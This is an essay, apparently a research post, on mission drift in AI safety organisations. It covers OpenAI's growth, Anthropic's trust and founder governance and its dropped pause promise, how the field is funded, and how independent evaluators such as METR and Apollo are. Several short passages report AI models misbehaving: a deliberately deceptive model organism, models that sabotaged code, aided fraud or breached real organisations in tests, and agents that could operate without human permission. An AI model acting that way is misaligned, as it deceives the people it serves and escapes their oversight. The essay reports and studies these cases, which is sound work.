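Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to supervise advanced AI, objected that researchers have to understand simple methods before complicated ones. He agreed that he would have made many of the same choices as Christiano, and that he should change course if those choices had made things worse. But he wanted the benefits counted as well as the harm. He argued that today's models could have been more dangerous or harder to monitor. Ngo answered that nobody can reliably work out what would otherwise have happened,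 which is why he looks at how people reasoned. His position is consistent, but it means he cannot show that the work did more harm than good, and he does not claim to.

Jan Kulveit, who led the COVID-19 forecasts at FHI, thought Ngo was asking too much of individuals. In early 2023 Kulveit's research group in Prague discussed several ways to make language models more capable, but decided not to publish them and worked on other things. It got no credit for this, and for the next few years it struggled to keep staff and raise money. In Kulveit's experience, the beliefs of people in such a position shift until the well-paid work seems harmless or even helpful, and they rarely tell themselves that they are doing harm for money. He would rather change the rewards than rely on self-sacrifice.

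If Kulveit is right, Ngo's explanation and the worry about growth are closer than they first appear, because people already tend to rationalise and a larger budget gives them more to rationalise. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (Ellen, 2024) made a similar point about working long hours among colleagues who are all paid by the same company. One reader replied that employees also influence the company, and that a company with more worried employees will take the danger more seriously. OpenAI's history gives some support to both views, since some worried employees helped to build ChatGPT and others resigned in protest.

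Another reply describes an effect of management layers, though at DeepMind. A former member of its communications and policy staff, who started in 2018, recalled that researchers had to describe existential risk from AI as alarmism. The resistance came from people in the middle of the organisation who approved public statements but did not know enough about the technology to see why anyone was worried. Changing the rule took months of argument. *Recursive Middle Manager Hell* predicts something similar, though these managers seem to have been ignorant of the problem more than ambitious for themselves.

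### Headcount, computing power, competition and aims

Competition was part of the plan before OpenAI had any staff, which helps to separate its effects from those of growth. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, and that it would be good if "someone other than Google" did it first. The founders could have set up a group to study the safety of other people's systems, but they decided to build the systems themselves, and most of what followed resulted from that choice.

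The price of computing power then made donations inadequate. By 2017, when OpenAI was still small, the founders expected to need billions of dollars and were already discussing a for-profit company. GPT-3 was later trained on 10,000 processors, and a laboratory with 20 researchers would have needed the same number. If each cost $10,000, the processors alone cost $100 million, more than three-quarters of everything that donors ever gave.

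OpenAI helped create the competition that later made it harder to change course. According to Ngo, DeepMind paid little attention to large language models until Irving arrived from OpenAI and persuaded his new colleagues that they were falling behind. The success of ChatGPT then brought many billions of dollars into the field. By that point, people at each company could say, largely correctly, that someone else would build the technology if they did not.

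Headcount explains much less of the change at OpenAI, which took its first outside investment when it had about 100 staff and did most of its hiring afterwards. Nor did recruits change its character by outvoting longer-serving staff in the board crisis, since most of the longer-serving staff agreed with them. OpenAI grew from about 375 people in January 2023 to 770 in November, so at least half of the staff during the crisis had joined a company that was already famous and valuable. But fewer than 70 people did not sign the letter. Even if all of them had been there since before January, about four-fifths of the longer-serving staff must have signed.

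There is more support for the worry that a larger budget turns a research organisation away from its mission. OpenAI needed far more money than donors would give, so it raised the money by promising investors and staff a share of the profits. Those investors and staff then had a great deal to lose and could resist any decision that put the company at risk. A safety group that uses donations to hire ten more researchers does not create this conflict, but a group of 30 that sells shares to pay for computing power might, even before it hires anyone else.

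## Anthropic, a company with rules meant to protect its mission

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, also sells shares to pay for computing power, but its founders began writing rules to protect its mission before it had a product. It was spun out of OpenAI in 2021 by seven former employees who worried that OpenAI was not developing AI safely. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written most of OpenAI's charter, so this was the second time he had tried to hold a company to its mission.

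Anthropic says its mission is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Because that mission includes building advanced AI, selling a powerful model is not in itself a sign that the company has drifted from it. The company's choices are informative when responsible development would slow it down or cost it money.

### From forty people to the stock market

The founders called the company a "focused research bet", meaning that a small group with a shared view of AI and its dangers would concentrate on one programme of research. But they believed that nobody could lead on safety through theory alone. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* (2023), they thought they had to build advanced models themselves, which made the bet expensive from the start.

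Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021 and another $580 million in April 2022, when it had about 40 staff, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). It released Claude in March 2023. Its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and, by the company's own figures, had passed $47 billion by May 2026. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* reports revenue of about $17 billion for July to September 2026.

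By then Anthropic had about 5,300 staff, over 130 times as many as in April 2022. If each manager has seven direct reports, a company of that size needs four layers of middle management, one more than it takes for managers to be insulated in Arnold's account.

Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026. On 20 November it announced that it had completed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). About $2 billion of that went to the founders for their own shares. Companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought another $26 billion of shares privately. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts the company's value at around $1.5 trillion.

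Anthropic's suppliers may put more pressure on it than its new shareholders do. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic must pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, or between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. It can't cancel most of the contracts, so it would have to keep paying for them even if it paused its work for safety reasons.

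But at the end of June Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to pay those bills for at least two years without any sales, and it has since raised much more. The expense alone would not prevent it from pausing for six months. Its leaders probably fear falling behind more than running out of money. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it does not get AI to improve AI.

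### A duty that outsiders can't enforce

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors must weigh its mission, its shareholders' interests, and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. A director who votes to delay a profitable model can therefore cite the law in defence.

The law does little to restrain a director who votes to release a harmful model. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) acknowledges that being a public benefit corporation does not make a company's directors answerable to the public, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Suppose the directors approve a model that earns the company $1 billion and does $3 billion of damage to other people. Those people may be able to sue the company for the damage, but they can't sue the directors for misjudging the balance between profit and harm. The shareholders can,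 but they have little financial reason to sue over a decision that earned their company $1 billion.

The mission is part of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document. Under Delaware law, changing a certificate normally requires approval from the board and then the stockholders. The protection therefore depends on who holds those votes, and Anthropic designed its other safeguards partly to control that.

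### A trust that chooses the directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees who are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. An early version appeared in the company's first investment documents in 2021, and Anthropic set up the present form in 2023. It works in several steps:

1. The Trust holds a special class of stock that pays no money but elects and removes certain directors.
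2. The number of those directors was to rise in stages until they formed a majority of the board.
3. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him. The Trust can't do so directly.
4. Trustees serve for one year and elect their own successors. Anthropic's board chose the first five.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, investors and customers asked Anthropic whether its own structure could lead to the same thing. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not. A failsafe gave investors one reason to feel safer. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow as Anthropic gained experience with the Trust and its technology became more powerful.

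Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, considers this failsafe the best part of the design. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes his argument, which draws on the case of Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of Ben & Jerry's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the partner permanent rights. Fried expects trustees whom investors can remove to be more careful, and to back off when investors strongly object.

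AI Lab Watch, a project that monitors AI companies' safety practices, criticised the same feature, complaining that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. This criticism is serious if Fried has predicted the trustees' behaviour correctly. Anthropic wrote that it needed the Trust because of possible extreme events, not for everyday business. Investors would have the most to lose in such events, so trustees who fear removal would be most likely to back off then.

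The failsafe was harder to use than this suggests. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on LessWrong, changing the Trust's powers in the certificate also required the votes of at least 75% of the board. On a board of five, that means four directors, so if the Trust had chosen three of the five, at least two of its choices would have had to agree. However, a separate Trust Agreement also governed the Trust, and the post leaves unclear how easily the stockholders could change that agreement.

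In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees had become a majority of the board. A month later one of them, Jay Kreps, stepped down. Ewan Kingston, a professor who teaches business ethics, worked out that this left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by stockholders. An evenly split board can block a proposal but can't impose a delay that the company's managers oppose.

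By Kingston's count, the Trust then had only three trustees: Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a foreign policy specialist; and Ben Bernanke, the economist. Kingston thought they covered foreign policy and economic disruption well, but not the danger of losing control of AI systems. Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees, has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Trustees without expertise on loss of control can still recognise a dishonest manager or a broken promise, but to judge whether a model is safe they have to rely on summaries from the people they oversee, as Michels's party members did.

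### Power moves to the founders

The stock market listing gave Anthropic's seven founders control over most matters put to a stockholder vote. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single new share that carries 50.1% of the votes on those matters, and the founders decide by majority how to vote it. The Trust's stock still elects most of the board, but the founders' share has enough votes to elect the remaining directors.

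Ordinary investors therefore have little power to push Anthropic towards quicker profits. Google and Amazon, which are among its largest suppliers, have even less because their shares carry no vote. But Anthropic still depends on them for resources, since they can decide how many chips to sell it and at what price.

As Mowshowitz reads the rules, the founders can also overrule the Trust if the employees join them. If he is right, the people the Trust is meant to check can together overrule it, and the Trust could win a dispute with the founders only if enough employees supported it or stayed neutral.

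Anthropic has tried to give the employees' votes to people who care about more than money. Employees have their own class of stock, with votes on a few special matters. Mowshowitz says they receive it almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. But a pledge does not end a person's interest in the share price. Suppose an employee owns 100 shares and pledges 80. If a safety delay lowers the price by $10, the employee loses $200 and the charity loses $800, and a generous employee may mind the charity's loss more.

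The same is true of the founders. Their stake of about 10% is worth roughly $150 billion at the offering price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. That would leave the seven of them with $30 billion, so none of them would need more money. But they would still have their status as founders, and the good causes they support would still depend on Anthropic's success.

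The founders' control can expire. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains that if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share and the employees' votes disappear. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover.

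Until then, Anthropic's rules protect its mission well from investors but poorly from the founders' own mistakes. The risk is similar to the one at MIRI, where two people settled every large question. It also resembles Michels's worry about leaders nobody can replace, except that Anthropic's founders have written their position into the company's rules.

### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules that required stricter safeguards if a model had certain dangerous capabilities, such as being able to give real help to someone making a biological weapon. If Anthropic could not introduce the safeguards in time, the policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, 2026).

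No law required Anthropic to keep this promise, and the company could revise the policy itself. Under the 2024 version, the chief executive and a senior safety officer proposed changes and the board approved them in consultation with the Trust. Neither the trustees nor anyone outside the company could veto a change.

For two years, while its demands were manageable, the policy seems to have worked much as its designers hoped. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed staff to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and the company activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version.

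On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds a list of public safety goals, which Anthropic will grade itself on but does not have to meet. Anthropic must also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and in some circumstances outside experts must review it.

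Anthropic gave three main reasons for the revision:

- The danger levels turned out to be hard to measure. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high either, and by the time longer studies finished, more powerful models were available.
- Governments had done less than it hoped. It had expected clear signs of danger to bring other companies and governments into joint action.
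- It might be impossible for one company to provide the strictest safeguards. A report by the research organisation RAND found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure and defined the strictest safeguards loosely enough to comply easily. It thought this would betray the policy's intent. Its decision not to do so counts in its favour, since a quiet change of definition would have attracted far less criticism.

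### Did competition and revenue move the line?

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argues that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments. He says it will instead make arguments that seem reasonable to itself and decide whether the benefits of a release outweigh the risks. He adds that the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

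There is a good case that revenue made the promise harder to keep. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that revenue rose twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, which implies an average of about $95 million per quarter in 2024. In the first quarter of 2026, when Anthropic dropped the promise, revenue was about $4.7 billion. A pause that cost the company a full quarter's revenue would have been about 50 times as expensive then as in 2024. Anthropic also raised $30 billion from investors in the month it dropped the promise. Neither fact shows what its leaders were thinking, but both are what one would expect if money had influenced the decision.

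Anthropic's third reason is the weakest. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because the safeguards might not be ready, which is the only situation in which the promise matters. It also writes that it recognised from the beginning that one company probably could not meet some of the later requirements alone. The new evidence was that governments had not stepped in to help.

Anthropic's better argument is that pausing alone may achieve nothing. If it stopped for six months while two competitors continued, the next dangerous model would arrive on about the same date, from a company that may be less careful. If that is right, Anthropic would lose its influence by pausing, and nobody would be safer.

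But the argument assumes that competitors would not slow down if Anthropic did. They may be hurrying partly because of Anthropic, just as Anthropic released a new model in September to keep pace with OpenAI. The argument also assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic at the front. That may be true, but everyone at Anthropic has a strong motive to believe it. Ngo criticised similarly convenient arguments at OpenAI.

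Some people also took the policy to be more binding than its wording. A member of Anthropic's staff, writing personally in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), points out that earlier versions included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The writer accepts that people could easily have thought the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. One reader replied on LessWrong that employees had said more than a dozen times, in explicit conversations, that the policy did bind the company. The reader had been asking because of an earlier dispute about whether Anthropic had promised not to push AI capabilities forward.

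The written warning counts in Anthropic's favour because the company gave a reason for such a change before making it. But the company sacrificed little by acting on that reason, since it gained more freedom and lost only some of its reputation.

Missing evidence could still move the judgement either way, and Anthropic's internal forecasts from late 2025 would help most. The timing would look like drift if the company expected its next models to trigger a pause. If it expected a pause to be years away, it had little to gain immediately, and its stated reasons would be easier to believe. The trustees' advice would also help, particularly if they objected and the board went ahead.

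Outsiders can track whether future changes loosen or tighten the rules. New evidence about danger should sometimes call for stricter rules and sometimes for looser ones. If evidence alone drove the revisions and each direction were equally likely, eight loosening changes in a row would happen by chance only once in 256 times. Version 3.0 loosened the rule about pausing and tightened the rules about reporting. But reporting rules constrain the company less than a pause rule does, because a company can publish an alarming report and still release the model.

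It would also help if Anthropic said now which agreement among companies or governments would make it restore the promise. If that agreement were reached and Anthropic found a new reason to refuse, there would be a strong case that it had drifted from its mission.

### What Anthropic gave up in 2026

In other decisions of the same year Anthropic did accept costs. They vary a great deal, and some were mostly words.

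| What Anthropic did | Likely cost |
|---|---|
| Opposed the use of AI for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons | Restrictions on its government business and a long court fight |
| Limited a model with strong hacking skills to selected organisations | Delayed sales |
| Paused riskier training environments and outside cyber tests | Several weeks of some research |
| Agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company | Staff time and some secrecy |
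| Called on the industry to slow down | Nothing until competitors agree |

The dispute with the US government is the clearest conflict between Anthropic's mission and its commercial interest. According to Financial Express, which draws on the prospectus, the administration moved to restrict Anthropic's government business after the company took its position. In August 2026 a court ruled largely in Anthropic's favour. In September an appeals court upheld a separate decision to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic could have avoided much of this by giving way. Its stand probably also pleased many of its staff and some customers, so it is uncertain how much the company lost overall. Still, a company that always put revenue first would probably not have chosen this fight.

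That choice is evidence against the strongest version of the worry about growth, because Anthropic had grown enormously and still accepted a loss for a reason that fits its mission. It doesn't settle the question about pausing, since a company that refuses one kind of customer can still develop its next model as fast as it likes.

The hacking model, Mythos Preview, is a more ambiguous case. Limiting access in April 2026 gave defenders time to repair their systems, but it also advertised the model's power to potential customers, so the delay may have cost the company very little.

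Anthropic made its summer pauses under pressure. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. This was a real sacrifice of research time and the sensible response to the accident. A company that cared only about lawsuits might well have done the same, so the pauses are weaker evidence of Anthropic's motives than its dispute with the government. They also affected only parts of its training, whereas the old promise was about whether to train more powerful models at all.

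In September Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to slow the release of new capabilities. *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) notes that Anthropic released its Opus 5.5 model soon afterwards. The release doesn't necessarily contradict the essay, because someone who believes that pausing alone is useless can sincerely ask for a joint pause and keep working until it comes. Mowshowitz found the same position in the prospectus: Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own, but will slow down only if the industry does.

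Still, that position doesn't require Anthropic to give anything up unless somebody else moves first. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the mission may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* The warning protects the company from angry shareholders if it later makes such a sacrifice, but doesn't oblige it to make one. The outside evaluators may matter more, because if they can publish their findings, they could make it embarrassing to release a model that Anthropic's own staff consider unsafe.

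### Safety research that sells and safety research that doesn't

A company can also drift from its mission through its choice of research, without breaking any promise. Anthropic's prospectus says that capability and safety reinforce each other in its work. This is often true. For example, a filter that blocks requests for weapons protects both the public from harm and the company from lawsuits. But work that serves both purposes can't show which one matters more to the company.

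In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams looked for safety research that companies have little incentive to pursue. They reviewed the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, sorted them by approach, and considered how much reason a company had to pursue each approach. One area with few papers and weak incentives was the study of "model organisms", which are AI models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the fault and test ways to fix it.

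Anthropic did some of this work early. Vox describes a 2023 meeting at which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, presented a project to build a deceptive version of Claude. The model's public goal was to be helpful, and its hidden goal was to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger wanted to know whether standard training would remove the deception. No customer wants such a model, so the project is better evidence of concern for safety than making Claude more polite would be.

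Anthropic still publishes unflattering results. In its controlled tests, models sabotaged code, assisted fraud and manipulated information. Business Today reported these findings alongside the company's plans for a share offering. A company concerned only with its share price would have had a reason to withhold them, although frank reports of danger can also make a product sound powerful.

A count of papers has the weakness that Holmstrom and Milgrom described, because papers are easy to count and easy to produce. A better measure would be the share of staff and computing power that goes to research without a commercial use, though this share can fall even as growth adds researchers. If, for example, ten of Anthropic's 40 people did such research in 2022 and 100 of its 5,300 did in 2026, their number would have grown tenfold while their share of staff fell from 25% to under 2%. The 100 would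 probably discover more than the original ten could, but have much less say in when the next model is released.

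## Many small organisations instead of a few large ones

If 100 safety researchers have little say inside a company of 5,300, they might achieve more in ten groups of ten. Some people who want the AI safety field to grow therefore propose adding organisations and keeping each one small. These organisations would not need the insulated managers Arnold describes, and if one drifted from its mission, only a small part of the field would drift with it.

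### How large the field is

Stephen McAleese estimated that the field had the equivalent of 400 full-time staff in 2022, with about 300 in technical research and the rest working on subjects such as policy. By September 2025, his estimate was about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work.

He found organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff worked on safety. The results are rough. One organisation, Apart Research, appears twice in his technical list, once with 10 staff and once with 40. He credited a Cambridge institute with 25 people, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work belonged in the count. Another reader thought he had missed many more people than he had wrongly included, because academics can work on safety without joining a safety organisation.

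His lists contain 113 active entries, averaging about ten people each. Some are safety teams inside companies, such as Anthropic's, with 40 people. The field was already growing in the way the proposal recommends. Between 2010 and 2025, the number of technical organisations grew by about 24% a year and their staff by about 21%, so the average group became slightly smaller.

A 2026 analysis of papers accepted at AI conferences suggests that much of the recent growth has come from outside these organisations. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 involved a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. Nine papers are too few to establish a reliable trend, and the analysis used a language model to classify papers as safety research. But if the 2026 figure is roughly right, most people who publish on AI safety don't depend on the field's own organisations or funders.

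### Tenfold growth every two years

Marius Hobbhahn had recently started a safety organisation when he wrote *There should be more AI safety orgs*, and he warned readers that this made him biased. His organisation, Apollo Research, studies whether AI systems secretly work against their developers' intentions ("scheming"). It began in 2023 with eight researchers and engineers, according to its founding announcement.

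Hobbhahn's argument starts with the applicants whom safety organisations reject. He guessed that there were two to twenty times as many people who could contribute as there were posts. The lower figure covers people who would be useful within a month, and the higher one includes those who would need up to half a year and a good mentor. Few people with families can live on short grants for independent research. He thought funders had little to lose by backing a new group, because if it failed, its members could join another, and many of them would never have worked on safety without it.

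Hobbhahn based his target for growth on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and employed about 130,000 people, and the Apollo space programme, which employed about 400,000. If alignment is as hard as either, a field of 100 to 500 people must become roughly a thousand times larger. If transformative AI arrived around 2040, as one forecast had it, the field could reach that size in time by growing tenfold every five years. Hobbhahn expected it by 2033 or sooner and wanted most of the growth to come early, so he preferred tenfold every two years. He thought a handful of existing organisations could manage tenfold growth in four years, but not in two.

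At Hobbhahn's rate, 400 people in 2022 would have grown to about 12,600 by 2025, more than eleven times McAleese's estimate. But the target rests on a weak comparison with the Manhattan Project. Most of the project's workers built and ran factories, which they could do because a much smaller number of scientists had worked out what the factories should make, and nobody has an equivalent plan for alignment.

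Critics told Hobbhahn that the field lacked research plans and mentors more than it lacked organisations. The same shortage of research leads may have limited Redwood. Hobbhahn replied that people learn to lead by trying, and that a new group could spend its first year repeating or extending other people's work. This is a reasonable way to train someone to run experiments, but it may not teach them to choose the right problem, since somebody else has already chosen it.

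Hobbhahn also suggested a "starter package" of $100,000 to $300,000 per person, which would let a group of up to five work for about a year. If the project didn't work out, its members could close the group. A group that closes unless its grant is renewed has less chance to find reasons to keep itself going, provided the funder doesn't renew the grant just to avoid an awkward conversation.

### What a small group can't do

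Ozzie Gooen, who was running a research group of two, made the case against small organisations. He was writing about effective altruism, but his points also apply to AI safety. In a larger organisation, managers can move people to a promising project quickly. He says Amazon built the first version of its Prime service in under two months largely because Jeff Bezos could do this. To change projects, someone in a tiny non-profit usually has to resign and apply for another job, which can take two to six months or more. The head of the non-profit is even harder to move, because the funders' trust may depend on that person.

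Gooen's other main point is that a narrow mission can keep people working on something that isn't useful. Suppose a non-profit exists only to develop one kind of safety test, and the test turns out to be useless. Its staff can serve the wider aim of making AI safe only by closing the organisation or rewriting its mission. Gooen expects them to become very good at finding reasons to carry on. A larger organisation could end the project and move most of them to other work, so they would have less reason to defend it.

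Funders often make this worse. In Gooen's experience, they rarely tell a group to close. Instead they say it isn't a good fit for them and suggest it try elsewhere, so the group may spend months applying for money and then survive in a "zombie" state, with too little funding to do its work.

He also doubts that small organisations avoid middle management. He thinks they hand the job to boards and funders, who do it part-time. Simple arithmetic supports him. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, advertised for a grantmaker who would direct more than $30 million in the first year. At $200,000 per researcher, $30 million would fund 30 groups of five. A working year of 1,800 hours would leave the grantmaker 60 hours for each group, or 12 for each researcher, including the time spent choosing them. A manager with seven staff has over 250 hours for each of them.

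Gooen's comparison with business is less convincing. Between 2005 and the time he wrote, Apple's value rose from $30 billion to $2.7 trillion, while all the start-ups funded by the investment programme Y Combinator reached a combined $600 billion. But he picked Apple after it had succeeded. An investor in 2005 could not have known which large company to choose, and some large companies of that time later collapsed.

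Others who want more centralisation don't want one giant organisation. One preferred about 20 organisations of 50 people each, and thought a single organisation of 1,000 would probably be the worst arrangement. Larger employers can offer health insurance, parental leave and experienced managers, which helps them recruit people in mid-career. Ministers are also more likely to meet someone from an organisation they have heard of.

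Growth can make staff more cautious, though. A former researcher at Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit, felt less free to share rough or controversial ideas as the organisation grew, because a mistake could damage its reputation and other teams' funding. The head of Rethink Priorities favours larger organisations, but guessed that other big ones keep poor projects going out of inertia or because of internal politics. Another critic of centralisation pointed out that if a group does only one thing and does it badly, donors can give to its rival instead. If the group does eight things, it is hard to tell from a donation which of them the donor values.

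Small groups can gain some of the benefits of size by sharing administration while keeping separate leadership. Rethink Priorities, for example, was Apollo's first fiscal sponsor, lending Apollo its legal status as a charity. This solves the administrative problem but doesn't make it easier to move staff or close a project. Gooen makes an exception for organisations that oversee or evaluate others, which he thinks have a good reason to be separate.

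### One funder behind many groups

A hundred small organisations are less independent than they look if the same people pay for most of them. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Between January 2024 and late 2025, it gave more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI, according to Transformer, which names Coefficient Giving as its own main funder.

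The newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Coefficient Giving provides 30% to 40% of the tracked money for AI safety research. The estimate needs some caution, because the newsletter describes the same $336 million first as AI safety grants since 2017 and later as grants to all causes since 2011. It also reports that the founder of Coordinal Research, a small safety group, wrote after the group failed that there was "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Coefficient Giving had turned down his request for $1 million. He is therefore not a neutral witness, but any group with no other likely source of money does depend on the funder in the way he describes.

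One dominant funder can change what a field does even if no organisation in it drifts. Suppose 50 groups work on one approach to safety and 50 on another, and the funder slightly misjudges which is more promising. Each year it renews 90% of the first kind and 60% of the second. After three years, about 36 of the first kind and 11 of the second survive, so the share of groups using the first approach has risen from 50% to 77%. Every surviving group has kept its mission and its views, so a researcher who studied the groups one at a time would find no drift.

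This would be desirable if the funder were right. If the funder is wrong, everybody could make the same mistake, with few rival funders to support an alternative. Transformer mentions a possible example, the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to understand an AI model by studying its internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Google DeepMind later reduced some of its work in the area. That doesn't prove Hendrycks right, since researchers also drop good ideas, but many separate groups had followed the same fashion.

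Funders may have less control than this suggests. In rough notes on the field, akrolsmir reports asking the former grantmaker Nick Beckstead why he had chosen to run an organisation. Beckstead answered that funders don't have very much control over outcomes. A funder can decide which groups exist but may struggle to influence what they do afterwards.

People in the field also find jobs and friends within the same small group. Transformer reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, was founded by someone from a leading AI company and has hired several others. Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that this had directly influenced any grant. Coefficient Giving requires staff who investigate or recommend grants to disclose certain close relationships.

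Disclosure deals with one kind of conflict, but it can't do much about conflicts that arise from people's career hopes. A young researcher at a non-profit may hope to work at Anthropic or OpenAI in two years. Even without threats, she can see that harsh criticism could hurt her chances. A group of five may also have no room to promote her, which makes her next employer's opinion more important than her present one's. Transformer's sources thought that people generally handled such tensions in good faith. Still, if nearly everyone in the field has the same few future employers, splitting them into more organisations will not give them more varied incentives.

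### Evaluators that need the companies they evaluate

Independence matters most for the groups that test AI companies' models and safety practices, and the two best known have adopted nearly opposite rules about money. METR is funded mostly by donations. It has accepted no funding from AI companies and can't take gifts from employees of the leading ones, which addresses the worry that Anthropic's staff will become the main donors to the company's overseers. But it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

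Apollo Research thinks evaluators should be paid. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that Apollo generally asks companies for a fair market price and refuses any payment that depends on the evaluation's result. Outside those contracts, Apollo takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't take part in evaluating it.

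| | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Payment from AI companies for evaluations | None accepted so far | Generally requested at market price |
| Gifts or investment | None from AI companies or from the leading companies' staff | None from companies it evaluates |
| Legal form | Non-profit | Public benefit corporation since 2026 |
| What a company could withdraw | Access and free use of models | Access and fees |

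An evaluator that earns a fifth of its income from one company has a clear reason to please that company. METR avoids this problem by refusing AI companies' money, but it still can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. It also has to hire people who understand the latest safety research, and *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* explains that this means competing directly with AI companies for staff. Refusing the companies' money therefore makes it harder for METR to pay its staff, which is one of its largest costs.

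METR has been unusually frank about how its need for access affects its work. In early 2026 it assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not have made such an operation hard to stop. The companies had no right to approve the report, but any of them could have left the project silently before agreeing to the release of its private information. METR also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions.

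Letting companies leave silently was the more serious concession. If ten companies joined such a project and the two with the worst results left, readers would see eight fairly reassuring cases and not know that any were missing. METR stands by its conclusions, and it published these weaknesses itself, which an evaluator mainly concerned with its reputation probably would not have done.

METR's terms of access have improved. An older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, describes only informal tests and says METR had no formal arrangements for access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would work inside the company with roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information,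 and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far.

Evaluators with less access have weaker rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access. At the lowest, groups such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio need Anthropic's permission to publish. At the highest, confidentiality rules prevent METR's other researchers from seeing the six researchers' work, even if they have separate projects with Anthropic. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that only the researchers directly involved know about unreleased models, and that they use codenames. These rules protect the companies' secrets, but they leave fewer colleagues who can spot a mistake.

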